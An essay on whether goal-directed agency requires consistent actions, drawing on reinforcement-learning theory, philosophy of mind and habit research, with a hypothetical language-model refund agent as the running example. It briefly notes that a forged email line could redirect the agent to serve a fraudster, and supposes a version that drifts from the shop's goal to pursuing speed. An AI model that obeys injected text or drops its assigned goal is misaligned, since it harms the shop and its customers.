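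They support this with a theorem from *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, which shows that any agent can be described as switching between the members of some set of other agents, and that there are infinitely many such sets. For the thermostat, the set could contain "always heat", which it follows when the room is cold, and "never heat", which it follows when the room is warm. As long as the temperature keeps crossing 20°C, the thermostat keeps switching, so relative to this set it counts as an agent that never stops learning. If the set instead contains the thermostat's complete rule, the thermostat can follow that rule all the time and never needs to switch.

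The theorem shows that an adaptive description is always available, but not that it is useful. Describing the thermostat as a perpetual learner lets us predict nothing more than the rule "heats below 20°C" does. Still, on Abel and colleagues' account, a system that always gives the same action for the same input can be adaptive, so this consistency doesn't rule out agency.

### The random number generator

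*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers a program that learns to play a video game from screen images that other software has shrunk. The shrinking could be part of the environment, in which case the agent receives small images, or part of the agent, which then receives large ones. The program behaves identically in both cases, but the best possible policy may differ because the large images can contain details that the small ones lack.

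We can also move the boundary past a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from its internal state. If the state of a simulated game includes the generator, the game becomes deterministic. Jiang writes this as s′ = T(s, a, σ), where the next state s′ depends on the current state s, the action a and a random number σ. The game is still random to a player who can't see σ.

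Jiang's generator is part of the game, but the same argument applies to the sampler, the part of a language model agent that draws its tokens. Kenton and colleagues write an agent's decision rule as a deterministic function of the available information and a source of noise. For the refund agent, the rule would be a = g(h, σ), where h is the history and σ is the noise.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model reads the kettle request and the order record and gives "refund" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" a probability of 0.3. The sampler draws σ between 0 and 1 and chooses the refund if σ is below 0.7. There are three ways to describe this:

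- If the sampler is outside the agent, the agent's output is the pair of probabilities. The same context always gives the same pair, so the agent is perfectly consistent. However, the environment then decides whether the customer gets the money.
- If the sampler is inside the agent and σ is not part of the input, the output is a decision. Two identical requests receive the same decision with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so 42% of pairs conflict.
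- If the sampler is inside and σ is part of the input, the agent is deterministic again. For example, σ = 0.42 always leads to a refund and σ = 0.85 always leads to a refusal.

Under all three descriptions, 1,000 identical requests produce about 700 refunds. Similarly, Jiang finds that in reinforcement learning, the expected reward of a fixed policy, averaged over the usual starting conditions, does not depend on where the boundary is drawn, but the optimal policy does.

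We therefore can't tell whether the refund agent satisfies a rule that agents must give the same action for the same input until we specify where the sampler belongs and whether σ is an input. The same ambiguity affects tests. Jiang describes returning a simulation to an earlier state by either restoring the computer's memory or replaying the observations and actions from the beginning. Restoring the memory also restores the random number generator, so the random variation disappears. Jiang warns that data collected from this fixed start misrepresent how random the system is. A shop that tested the refund agent with one fixed seed could measure 100% agreement even though 42% of pairs of customers with identical cases received conflicting decisions.

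### Candidate boundaries for a language model agent

An evaluator has to decide whether components other than the sampler fall inside the agent's boundary. The table uses illustrative figures to show how the verdict on the kettle request changes as that boundary widens.

| Inside the boundary | Output | Consistency on identical requests |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 | Complete, apart from numerical variation on the servers |
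| The model and sampler, with one context | "Refund" or "refuse" | 58% of pairs agree |
| The model, scaffold and memory | A payment or a refusal | 73% if the scaffold takes a majority vote of five answers; lower if stored notes differ |
| A group of such systems | The shop's decision | Can be higher or lower than that of any member |

At the narrowest boundary, which includes only the weights, consistency is easy to achieve but shows little about agency. The weights cannot pay anyone, and they don't change during use. Kenton and colleagues say that a frozen policy is generally not an agent, although the training process that produced it is. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of agency on theirs but counts language models as adaptive because their responses change with the conversation. The two papers differ on which changes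 count as adaptation, which is also the issue in the fourth of Abel and colleagues' claims. In practice, Miehling and colleagues treat the agent as a model with access to tools, which is closer to the third row of the table.

A scaffold can make the system more consistent than its model. If the scaffold asks the model for five independent answers and follows the majority, the probability of a refund rises from 0.7 to about 0.84, and the share of agreeing pairs rises from 58% to 73%. An evaluator who tests only the model will therefore underestimate the system's consistency.

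Memory can have the opposite effect. Suppose the scaffold does not take a vote, and a stored note about the customer's earlier returns lowers the probability of a refund from 0.7 to 0.4. A run with the note and a run without it will agree only 46% of the time. If the memory is outside the agent, the note is part of the input, so the two runs had different inputs and their disagreement is not a failure of repeatability. If the memory is inside the agent, the agent received the same request twice and responded with different probabilities.

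A component that stores information can be part of either the agent or its environment. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study how an environment can serve as an agent's memory. They define an "artifact" as an observation that guarantees that a particular different observation occurred earlier. For example, a reader who sees a folded page knows that she stopped there. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one other observation can be dropped from that history without losing information about the next observation.

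Martin and colleagues also trained simple learning programs to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. A program with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more total reward when it could see the shortest path than one with 64 that could not see it. Because that path was fixed in advance, it may have guided the program rather than recorded its past. However, they also report evidence of the effect when a path formed during the interaction.

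The shop's order database can also serve as the agent's memory. If only the agent can issue refunds, a record marked "refunded" guarantees that an earlier refund went through. The agent can then refuse a second refund even if the scaffold has deleted its notes. Martin and colleagues treat such records as part of the environment, although the records work as memory. An evaluator who sees the agent refuse the second request therefore can't infer that the agent has a memory of its own.

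In a group, we must also decide how many agents there are. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how good they are. Their detailed model of the system contains two agents and a coarser model contains one, and they consider both accurate. In another case, a human and a robot share the same objective, and the procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The procedure therefore cannot yet reliably count the agents in a group that works towards one goal.

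A group of agents can be much less consistent than its members. Suppose a shop sends each request at random to one of two refund agents, one told to refund all kettles and the other told to refuse them all. Each agent always makes the same decision about kettles, but two identical kettle requests to the shop will get conflicting decisions half the time. A customer could rightly complain about this inconsistency, yet tests of the individual agents would miss it.

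### Is agency only a matter of perspective?

Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is a property of the perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. The objection matters in practice because the shop in the sampler example could call its agent perfectly consistent by counting the sampler as part of the environment, without changing any of the agent's decisions.

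The best reply is that a result can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger's speed may be zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the track, and anyone can check both facts. Likewise, anyone who puts the sampler inside the refund agent and leaves σ out of the input will find that 58% of pairs agree. The shop's claim of perfect consistency is misleading only if the shop doesn't say where it put the sampler. Kagan and colleagues seem to need a frame too, since the class of a language model depends on how an observer treats its prompt. They also acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its environment can be fuzzy, especially when systems are nested.

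But the comparison with speed is imperfect. Physics has equations for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues offer no mathematical definition of a reference frame and no formal proof of their main claim. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports, because a verdict can depend on the frame even if some frames are better than others. For example, if a regulator wants to know why a customer was refused, a boundary that leaves out the sampler omits part of the cause. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible criterion.

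### What to record before measuring

An evaluator should write down the frame before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose whichever boundary gives the better score. For the refund agent, the record could contain:

- the purpose of the test, such as finding out how often customers with identical cases receive different decisions
- the components inside the boundary, including the model version, sampler settings, instructions, tools and memory, and whether the developers who retrain the model also count
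- the components outside it, such as the order database, the customers and the shop's staff
- what stays the same between runs: for example, the evaluator replays the same messages and database replies and clears the memory, but uses a new seed each time
- what counts as the action, such as the final payment or refusal rather than the wording of the reply
- the variables that the evaluator will change, such as the delivery date, and how (Kenton and colleagues advise using only variables that one can clearly measure and intervene on)
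- the goal under test, and what behaviour would count as evidence against it
- which changes count as adaptation: a new way of searching for orders might count, while an updated order record would not.

If two boundaries suit the purpose equally well, the evaluator should report results for both. For the kettle request, the evaluator would report both the model's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the 58% agreement between decisions.

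## Whether goal-directed behaviour requires the same action for the same input

When the sampler is counted as part of the refund agent, the agent gives conflicting decisions for 42% of pairs of identical kettle requests. The agent may be pursuing its goal unreliably, or it may have no goal at all. The second conclusion follows only if agency depends on consistency, as Perrier and Bennett argue at length.

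### The case for necessity

They start from the idea that an observer has to be able to pick a system out, and recognise it again later, before asking whether it plans or reasons. This leads them to four conditions:

- **Identifiability:** at any given moment, an observer can tell what belongs to the agent and what does not. This takes clear criteria, a way of checking them, and a causal difference between the agent and its surroundings.
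- **Continuity:** the agent keeps its identity from one moment to the next within a session.
- **Persistence:** it keeps its identity across separate sessions, and small disturbances do not dissolve it.
- **Consistency:** its outputs and the descriptions of it do not contradict each other, and its actions fit its objectives and intentions.

Meeting these conditions is not enough to make something an agent. People meet them by having a body and a unified mind, corporations through stable legal practices, and older software agents through fixed formal code. Perrier and Bennett require only a minimal degree of continuity, and they write that "an immutable system is not agentic".

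They then list four properties of language models that put the conditions in doubt. A model is stateless, so the refund agent has a record of yesterday's refund only if the scaffold includes it in the prompt. The model is also stochastic and sensitive to wording. Its input is all text, so the agent has only a description of a kettle to work from, and an ambiguous or malicious sentence in an order note can change what it treats as fact.

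The difficulty is clearest when a model answers repeated calls without memory or tools, because an observer has only the prompts and replies. If two replies to the same prompt conflict, the observer cannot tell from this record whether one agent was inconsistent or two agents answered.

Scaffolds help only partly, according to Perrier and Bennett. A memory store lets the agent refer to past decisions, but two agents can share one model and have overlapping memories, which makes it unclear how many agents there are. Tool calls leave orderly logs, but the model still chooses each call by generating text. A planning module makes reasoning more systematic, but a single contradictory token can ruin the plan.

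The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A system is an agent only if it is identifiable, continuous, persistent and consistent.
2. Language models are stateless, stochastic, sensitive to wording and confined to text.
3. Because of these properties, nothing guarantees that an agent built on a language model meets the conditions in premise 1.
4. Scaffolds reduce the problem but do not remove it.
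5. So nobody should assume that a language model agent is an agent in the normal sense. Someone has to measure how far it meets the conditions.

Perrier and Bennett also draw the stronger conclusion that language model agents are not normal agents. This does not follow from premise 3, since a system can meet a condition without being guaranteed to. If "normal" means "guaranteed to meet the conditions", the stronger conclusion does follow, but it does not settle whether a particular system is an agent.

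To require the same action for the same input, the argument must also assume that an observer can recognise an agent again only if identical inputs produce identical actions. This assumption is false. Suppose one shop's agent refunds the kettle with probability 0.9 and another shop's agent with probability 0.6. In 100 identical requests, the first will usually issue 84 to 96 refunds and the second 50 to 70. An observer with both records could easily tell the agents apart, although neither always responds to the request in the same way. The observer needs more observations when actions are random, but can still recognise an agent as long as its probabilities stay the same.

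### The objections that Perrier and Bennett answer

One objection is that almost every agent has these problems. A model's weights arguably store information much as a memory does, and its answers to a repeated question are usually similar. Perrier and Bennett reply that nobody can reliably locate particular memories in the weights, that the stored information can be false, and that small manipulations easily make the answers inconsistent. The first two points are fairly weak, because human memories are also hard to locate and sometimes false.

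*Agent Identity Evals* concedes that other agents may be stochastic too, but holds that randomness is central to a language model agent in a way that it is not to an agent with a body. The source of the randomness does not seem more important than the amount, however. An engineer can remove nearly all of it by fixing the random seed and eliminating numerical variation on the servers, and it would be odd to say that the refund agent only then became an agent.

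Another objection is that identity doesn't matter as long as the system works. People and corporations vary in their behaviour, and we still call them agents. Perrier and Bennett answer that a person continues to exist however anyone describes her, while a language model agent has nothing comparable to keep its identity fixed. They accept that this may matter little when the stakes are low, and that future models might overcome it. This is their best reply, but it depends on sensitivity to wording, not on randomness. Fixing the random seed will not help if a forged line in an email can make the refund agent work for a fraudster.

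They also conjecture that more stable systems are generally less versatile. This trade-off looks avoidable for repeatability, at least, because fixing the server's random seed doesn't change the model's probabilities.

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) turns three of the conditions into measurements. It uses a distance d, between 0 and 1, to compare states of the scaffold. An agent in state s is identifiable if d(s, s_ref) is no greater than a chosen tolerance, where s_ref is the state that represents its intended identity. Continuity at step u is 1 − d(s_u, s_{u−1}). Consistency is high if the agent's answers to the same question about its identity have similar meanings across independent runs.

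Suppose ten instructions define the refund agent, d is the share of them that differ, and the tolerance is 0.2. If one instruction drops out of the prompt at each of three steps, continuity is 0.9 each time. But after the third step the distance from the reference state is 0.3, which exceeds the tolerance, so the agent is no longer identifiable. Measuring identifiability as well as continuity can therefore catch slow drift that continuity alone would miss. None of the three measures requires identical outputs. An agent's answers about its identity may also be weak evidence of how it decides refunds.

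### Perfect consistency without a goal

A lookup table can always give the same output for the same input, but that is not enough to make it an agent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation. Its programmers list every string of sentences that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random, and types that string's second sentence. After the next remark, it looks for strings that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. In a variant, the programmers store a tree with exactly one reply to each possible remark.

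Either machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed. Block nevertheless says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers thought of every reply beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the brilliance of his play is theirs.

Block reaches the same verdict on both versions, although the tree always gives the same reply to the same conversation and the other machine chooses among replies at random.

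Block's example is about intelligence, but it also applies to goals. A refund table that stored one decision for every phrasing of every request would have repeatability and invariance, but only the people who filled it in would have chosen the entries for the sake of their outcomes. Block does not apply this reasoning to all machines. He says that if engineers built in general methods of learning and problem solving, the resulting intelligence would be the machine's own.

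Block considers the objection that nobody could build such a table, since one estimate puts the number of strings at 10^1500, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible because he is attacking a definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects to a different step, and locates the fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes. That would change how one detects the fault, but regular replies would still not be sufficient for intelligence.

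The digger wasp *Sphex* is a favourite living example among cognitive scientists. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, the wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes in to inspect, comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. One wasp reportedly did this forty times. Philosophers have retold the story to show that behaviour can look thoughtful but be purely mechanical. They take the wasp's consistency as evidence against purpose rather than as a condition of agency.

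Real wasps are less regular than the one in the anecdote. Keijzer (2013) traces the anecdote in *The Sphex story* to Henri Fabre, who also found a colony where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested one wasp that broke the routine after its prey was moved four times on one day and seven times on another. Jane Brockmann (1985) tested 31 wasps by moving the prey to 15 positions in random order. Twelve repeated the inspection all 15 times, ten broke the routine, five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

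The repetition may be useful. Some wasps use the trip inside to turn round, and Brockmann thought the repeated visits were almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck when the wasp pulls it in backwards. The twelve persistent wasps may therefore have been following a blind routine or doing something sensible. To find out which, researchers need experiments that change what the behaviour achieves, not just counts of repetitions.

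### Randomness that serves a goal

In the game of matching pennies, Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna wins a penny from Ben if the sides match, and Ben wins a penny from Anna if they differ. If Anna shows heads with probability p, she wins an average of 2p − 1 pennies per round when Ben shows heads and 1 − 2p when he shows tails. If Ben knows p, he can choose whichever is worse for her, which limits her average to −|2p − 1|. This is highest at p = 0.5, where she breaks even on average. At p = 0.9 she can lose an average of 0.8 pennies per round, and if she always shows heads she can lose every round.

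A more complicated deterministic policy would not protect Anna. Even if her choice depended on the entire history of the game, Ben could work out her next move and win every round if he knew the rule. Her safest policy can give different actions for the same history. Two runs from the same point then agree only half the time, the lowest rate possible with two actions.

In this game Anna behaves exactly like a coin-tossing machine, which has no goal, but she would change her probabilities if the payoffs changed, and the machine would not. Suppose she now wins three pennies when both coins show heads. Her average is then 4p − 1 when Ben shows heads and 1 − 2p when he shows tails. The amount she can guarantee is highest where these are equal, so she would change p to 1/3. She would show heads less often because Ben now has more reason to avoid heads.

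Shops face a similar problem with fraud. If the refund agent asked for a photograph only when a claim exceeded €50, dishonest customers might learn to claim €49. The shop could do better by having the agent ask at random, with a probability that rises with the amount claimed.

Randomness can also help when there is no opponent. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), describes a corridor of three squares with an exit at the right-hand end. The agent starts on square 1, at the left, and receives a reward of −1 for each step. On squares 1 and 3, the actions "left" and "right" work normally, though going left from square 1 has no effect. On square 2, they are reversed. All three squares look the same to the agent.

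An agent that always goes right moves from square 1 to square 2, then back to 1, and so on for ever. An agent that always goes left never leaves square 1. If the agent responds only to its latest observation, these are its only deterministic policies, and both trap it. Now suppose that it goes right with probability p at every step, and let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the expected number of steps to the exit from each square:

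E₁ = 1 + pE₂ + (1 − p)E₁

E₂ = 1 + pE₁ + (1 − p)E₃

E₃ = 1 + (1 − p)E₂

The first equation gives E₁ = 1/p + E₂. Putting this and the third equation into the second gives E₂ = (3 − p) / (p(1 − p)), and therefore

E₁ = (4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p))

Setting the derivative to zero gives p² − 4p + 2 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59, and the expected number of steps is then 6 + 4√2, or about 11.66. Sutton and Barto give the same probability and a value of about 11.6 steps. The formula also matches their figures for two nearly deterministic policies, which are about 44 steps on average if the agent goes right 95% of the time and about 82 if it goes left 95% of the time.

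The corridor disproves only the narrow requirement that a goal-directed agent must give the same action for the same latest observation. An agent that remembers its own moves can leave in three steps with a deterministic policy of going right, left and right again. In the corridor, randomness makes up for a lack of memory. Matching pennies is a better counterexample to the requirement that an agent must give the same action for the same whole history, because more memory would not help Anna. In both cases, though, the policy itself can stay fixed.

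### One end, many routes

In an older tradition, writers identified purpose by how behaviour varies. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo near Juliet. If a card is between the filings and the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If a wall is between the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way to reach her. The filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing blocks them, whereas Romeo can change his path to reach the same end.

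Later writers tried to state this more exactly. Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), held that goal-directed behaviour fits its circumstances so as to produce a certain outcome, and would still have fitted them if they had been different within some range. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, in *Teleology Revisited* (1977), discussed two marks of such behaviour, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means that the system can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points. Persistence means that it keeps pursuing the goal when something interferes. Perrier and Bennett use "persistence" in a different sense.

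*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a related test for when it is legitimate to explain behaviour by thoughts and wants. The explanation must unify episodes that would otherwise seem unconnected. A thermostat fails this test because "heats when cold" already covers everything it does. The refund agent does better because looking up an order number, searching by email address and asking the customer a question have little in common except that each helps it find out whether the order qualifies.

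This tradition shows that a tester can easily mistake purposeful variation for inconsistency. When the refund agent gets an error message and switches from order numbers to email addresses, a tester who ignores the message would mark it down for the behaviour that best reveals its goal. The tradition does not show that goal-directed systems behave randomly. Romeo changes his route because there is a wall, and if he met the same wall the next night, he could climb it in the same way and his behaviour would be no less goal-directed.

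### How much noise a goal can survive

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks what makes it true that someone has a belief or a desire. The intentional stance works only if behaviour has some order, but the order can be imperfect. He compares several pictures of the same pattern, each with a different amount of random noise. On his account, a pattern is real if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every dot, even if the description has to include some exceptions.

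We can apply this to the refund agent. Suppose that an observer has 1,000 of its decisions, half on orders that qualify under the shop's rules and half on orders that do not. Listing the decisions one by one takes 1,000 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The observer could instead state the rules and then list the exceptions. If the agent departs from the rules independently in a fraction q of cases, the exceptions take about 1,000 × H(q) bits, where

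H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

| Departures from the rules (q) | Bits needed for the exceptions | Pairs of identical requests that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 | 98% |
| 10% | 469 | 82% |
| 25% | 811 | 63% |
| 40% | 971 | 52% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 50% |

If stating the rules takes 100 bits (again an illustrative figure), the rule-based description is shorter as long as q is below about 32%. At that limit, only 56% of identical pairs agree. With 10,000 decisions, those 100 bits matter less, and the limit rises to about 44%. An agent that follows the rules with probability 0.7 would therefore pass the test on either record, though narrowly on the shorter one.

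This standard is permissive. Near its limit, a prediction that the agent will follow the rules would be right only slightly more often than a coin toss. Dennett also accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no further fact about which observer is right. For example, one might say that the agent follows the rules with 10% noise, and the other that it tries to please customers with 12% noise.

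Dennett contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who would want a hidden process in which the pattern exists in pure form before noise obscures it. A language model agent partly fits this description, since its sampler adds randomness at a known point. But without that randomness, the agent would always follow the rules only if its most likely action always obeyed them.

People also choose inconsistently when they face the same choice twice. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked 80 people to choose between the same 100 pairs of gambles on two occasions, and about a quarter of the choices changed. Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, found that nearly a third of subjects reversed a repeated choice. If people were equally consistent on every pair, 75%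 agreement would mean that about 85% of choices went to the gamble the person usually preferred.

These reversals differ somewhat from the refund agent's. A person who chooses again has a different history, having already chosen once, whereas an engineer can clear the agent's memory and replay exactly the same input. Some pairs of gambles may also be so evenly matched that the person hardly cares which one to take. Still, anyone who concludes from a moderate rate of reversals that the agent has no goal has to explain why people with a similar rate do have goals. Perrier and Bennett would point to a person's body and unified mind, but that explanation relies on something other than repeatability.

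### Which kinds of consistency are necessary

The following versions of the refund agent are invented. Each decides on an order from day 12, which qualifies for a refund, and an order from day 45, which does not.

| Version | Chance of refund on day 12 | Chance of refund on day 45 | Identical pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
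| Follows the rules, with much noise | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Follows the rules, with little noise | 98% | 2% | 96% |

The version that always pays is perfectly consistent, but nothing in its decisions suggests that it is following the 30-day rule. The noisy rule-follower gives different decisions in about a third of identical pairs, yet its decisions clearly depend on the rule. Goal-directed behaviour requires the probabilities to favour actions that serve the goal, and to shift when the relevant facts change. It does not require any particular rate of agreement between identical cases, although a higher rate makes the goal easier to detect and the agent more useful.

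Outcome consistency is not necessary either. A beginner who loses every chess game against a master can still be trying to win.

Goal-directed behaviour requires some consistency across inputs that mean the same thing, but that consistency can be far from complete. Consider an agent that decides refund requests under rules that depend on the delivery date. If replacing "return" with "send back" changed the probability of a refund as much as moving the delivery date from day 12 to day 45, there would be no more reason to say that the agent follows the rules than that it reacts to particular words. If the wording changed the probability by five percentage points and the date changed it by sixty, the rules would still explain most of the agent's behaviour.

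Goal stability is the strongest candidate for a requirement, because a goal has to last long enough to guide the actions it explains. The kettle refund takes four steps. An agent that drew a new goal at random before each step might look up the order for one purpose and ask for confirmation for another, so its actions as a whole would not serve any goal. This stability is close to the minimal continuity that Perrier and Bennett ask for.

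How long the goal must last depends on what the observer claims. The claim that the agent was trying to settle one request requires its goal to hold for those four steps, while the claim that it follows the shop's rules requires the goal to hold across requests, perhaps for months. The fixed-seed version switches from following the rules to pursuing speed at the thirtieth request. It is goal-directed throughout, but after the switch it no longer has the goal the shop gave it.

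## Telling goal-directed action from fixed response

A refund agent that pays every kettle claim on day 12 may do so because the refund gives customers what the shop owes them, or simply because a request and a recent delivery date trigger a payment. Records of ordinary cases can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same payments. Psychologists faced the same problem with rats that press levers for food. They solved it by changing what a press produced and checking whether the rats' pressing changed too.

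### Making the food unattractive

A hungry rat may press a lever to get food, or the sight of the lever may trigger the press directly because food has so often followed pressing in the past. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished between these possibilities in two experiments. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of whether they pressed. The rats received the two foods on separate days in the first experiment and alternately within each session in the second.

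Adams and Dickinson then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing, and the control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever but delivered no food. In both experiments, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the rats averse to the free food.

The control group rules out the explanation that any rat with a new food aversion presses less. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

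Withholding the food matters just as much, because if each press had produced an unpleasant pellet, the bad experience could have made a rat press less even if it didn't know what the lever did. Without new pellets, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that a change in an outcome's value should directly affect an action only if the animal knows that the action produces the outcome and can judge the outcome by its current needs.

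### Long training and habits

After moderate training, rats work less for a food that has been devalued. Dickinson and his colleagues were the first to show that after extensive training, rats keep pressing a lever for it. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit, meaning a response that a cue triggers automatically, whatever the outcome is now worth. Goal-directed behaviour does not require repeatability, and since habits are also highly reliable mappings from stimulus to response, repeatability is not good evidence that behaviour is goal-directed.

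Producing habits in people by the same method has been much harder. According to de Wit and colleagues, only one earlier experiment had succeeded, a study of 31 people by Tricomi and colleagues (2009). De Wit and colleagues made five attempts, including two replications of that study. In each attempt, they trained participants, made one or two of the outcomes worthless, and tested the participants without feedback.

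| Task | People | Amounts of training compared | Change in responding for the devalued outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Average reduction of 74%, against 2% for the outcome that still mattered |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Average reduction of 79%, against no reduction for the outcome that still mattered |
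| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | People responded mainly for coins that kept their value, after either amount of training |
| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 0.24 fewer presses per second after short training, 0.40 fewer after long |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 1.1 fewer presses per second after short training, 1.65 fewer after long |

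The experimenters devalued a shock, for example, by disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist and telling the participant. In the snack experiments, they let people eat one snack until they wanted no more of it. Longer training did not reliably make people less sensitive to these changes. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, since the 48-trial group differed from the 4-trial group. But the 96-trial group did not, which is hard to explain if repetition builds habits.

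De Wit and colleagues do not conclude that people are immune to habits, since their participants may have needed more practice. One diary study suggests that a new habit takes 66 days to form on average. They also point out that the test measures only the balance between habit and goal-directed control, so someone who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. *Kicking the habit* (2018) adds a third possibility. It re-examined a test from de Wit's earlier work and found that people had knowledge about the outcomes that could have controlled their seemingly habitual behaviour. Continuing to respond is therefore weaker evidence of a fixed response than changing behaviour is of a goal-directed one.

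### Breaking the link between action and outcome

A second test leaves the food as attractive as before but changes whether pressing produces it. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, lists it alongside devaluation as a way to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit. The strength of the link is often written as a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

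Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 20% of the minutes in which it presses a lever and in none of the minutes in which it doesn't. The difference between these two probabilities, ΔP, is 0.2. The experimenter then adds free pellets in 20% of the minutes without a press. Food follows pressing as often as before, but ΔP is now zero. A rat that presses for the sake of the food has no reason to continue once it has noticed the change.

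But the rat can notice the change only by experiencing the new arrangement, so this version of the test can't withhold feedback. A test can withhold feedback from a person who is told about the change, or from a language model agent that reads a notice of it.

### Stored values and models of the world

The same tests apply to artificial systems that learn from rewards, where engineers know how each system works. A model-free learner stores an estimate Q of how well each action has turned out. After each action it adjusts the estimate towards the reward r that it has just received, by a fraction α:

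Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

A model-based learner instead stores the probability that each action a leads to each outcome o, and how much each outcome is worth, u(o). It combines them when it has to choose:

value(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) u(o)

Suppose both learners have found that pressing a lever always produces food worth 1, and that waiting produces nothing. They then learn, away from the lever, that the food is now worth −1. When they return to the lever, the model-based learner calculates that pressing is worth −1 and doesn't press. The model-free learner still estimates that pressing is worth 1, because it didn't press the lever to get the bad food. If the test delivers no food and the learning rate α is 0.1, this estimate falls to 0.9 after one press and to about 0.35 after ten. The model-free learner's first choice therefore distinguishes it from the model-based learner more clearly than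 its later choices do.

With enough feedback, the two learners can become indistinguishable in behaviour. If free food arrives as often as earned food and pressing takes a little effort, a model-free learner that sometimes waits will eventually learn that waiting is better, though more slowly than the model-based learner.

Some evidence suggests that the model-based calculation resembles goal-directed control in people. De Wit and colleagues describe two studies that used a separate decision task to estimate how much people relied on model-based and model-free learning. People who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better when an outcome lost its value. Reliance on model-free learning did not predict how well they adjusted, so it seems to be a poor measure of habit.

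Passing a devaluation test establishes that information about the outcome controls a system's action, but it does not prove that the system uses model-based calculation. Engineers could train a model-free system on thousands of games in which a sign displays the food's current value. The system would learn to press when the sign shows a high number, and it would then pass the test in any new game with such a sign.

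### The causal version

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects. They contrast agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as any valve, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their procedure for finding agents can be followed on a small example. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The causal graph has three variables:

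D → X → U

D is the mouse's choice, X is its position, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of cheese after choosing right is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), or 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. The experimenter changes p and q, lets the mouse learn about each change, and records its choice. The table starts with Kenton and colleagues' values and then changes them.

| Change | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
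|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way (p = 0.25) | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Both of these | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up | 50% | 50% | Neither |

If the mouse switches sides in the second and third rows, its decision rule depends on both q and p. A clockwork mouse that always turns right does as well as the real mouse in the first row, but its perfect consistency makes it miss most of the cheese in two of the other rows.

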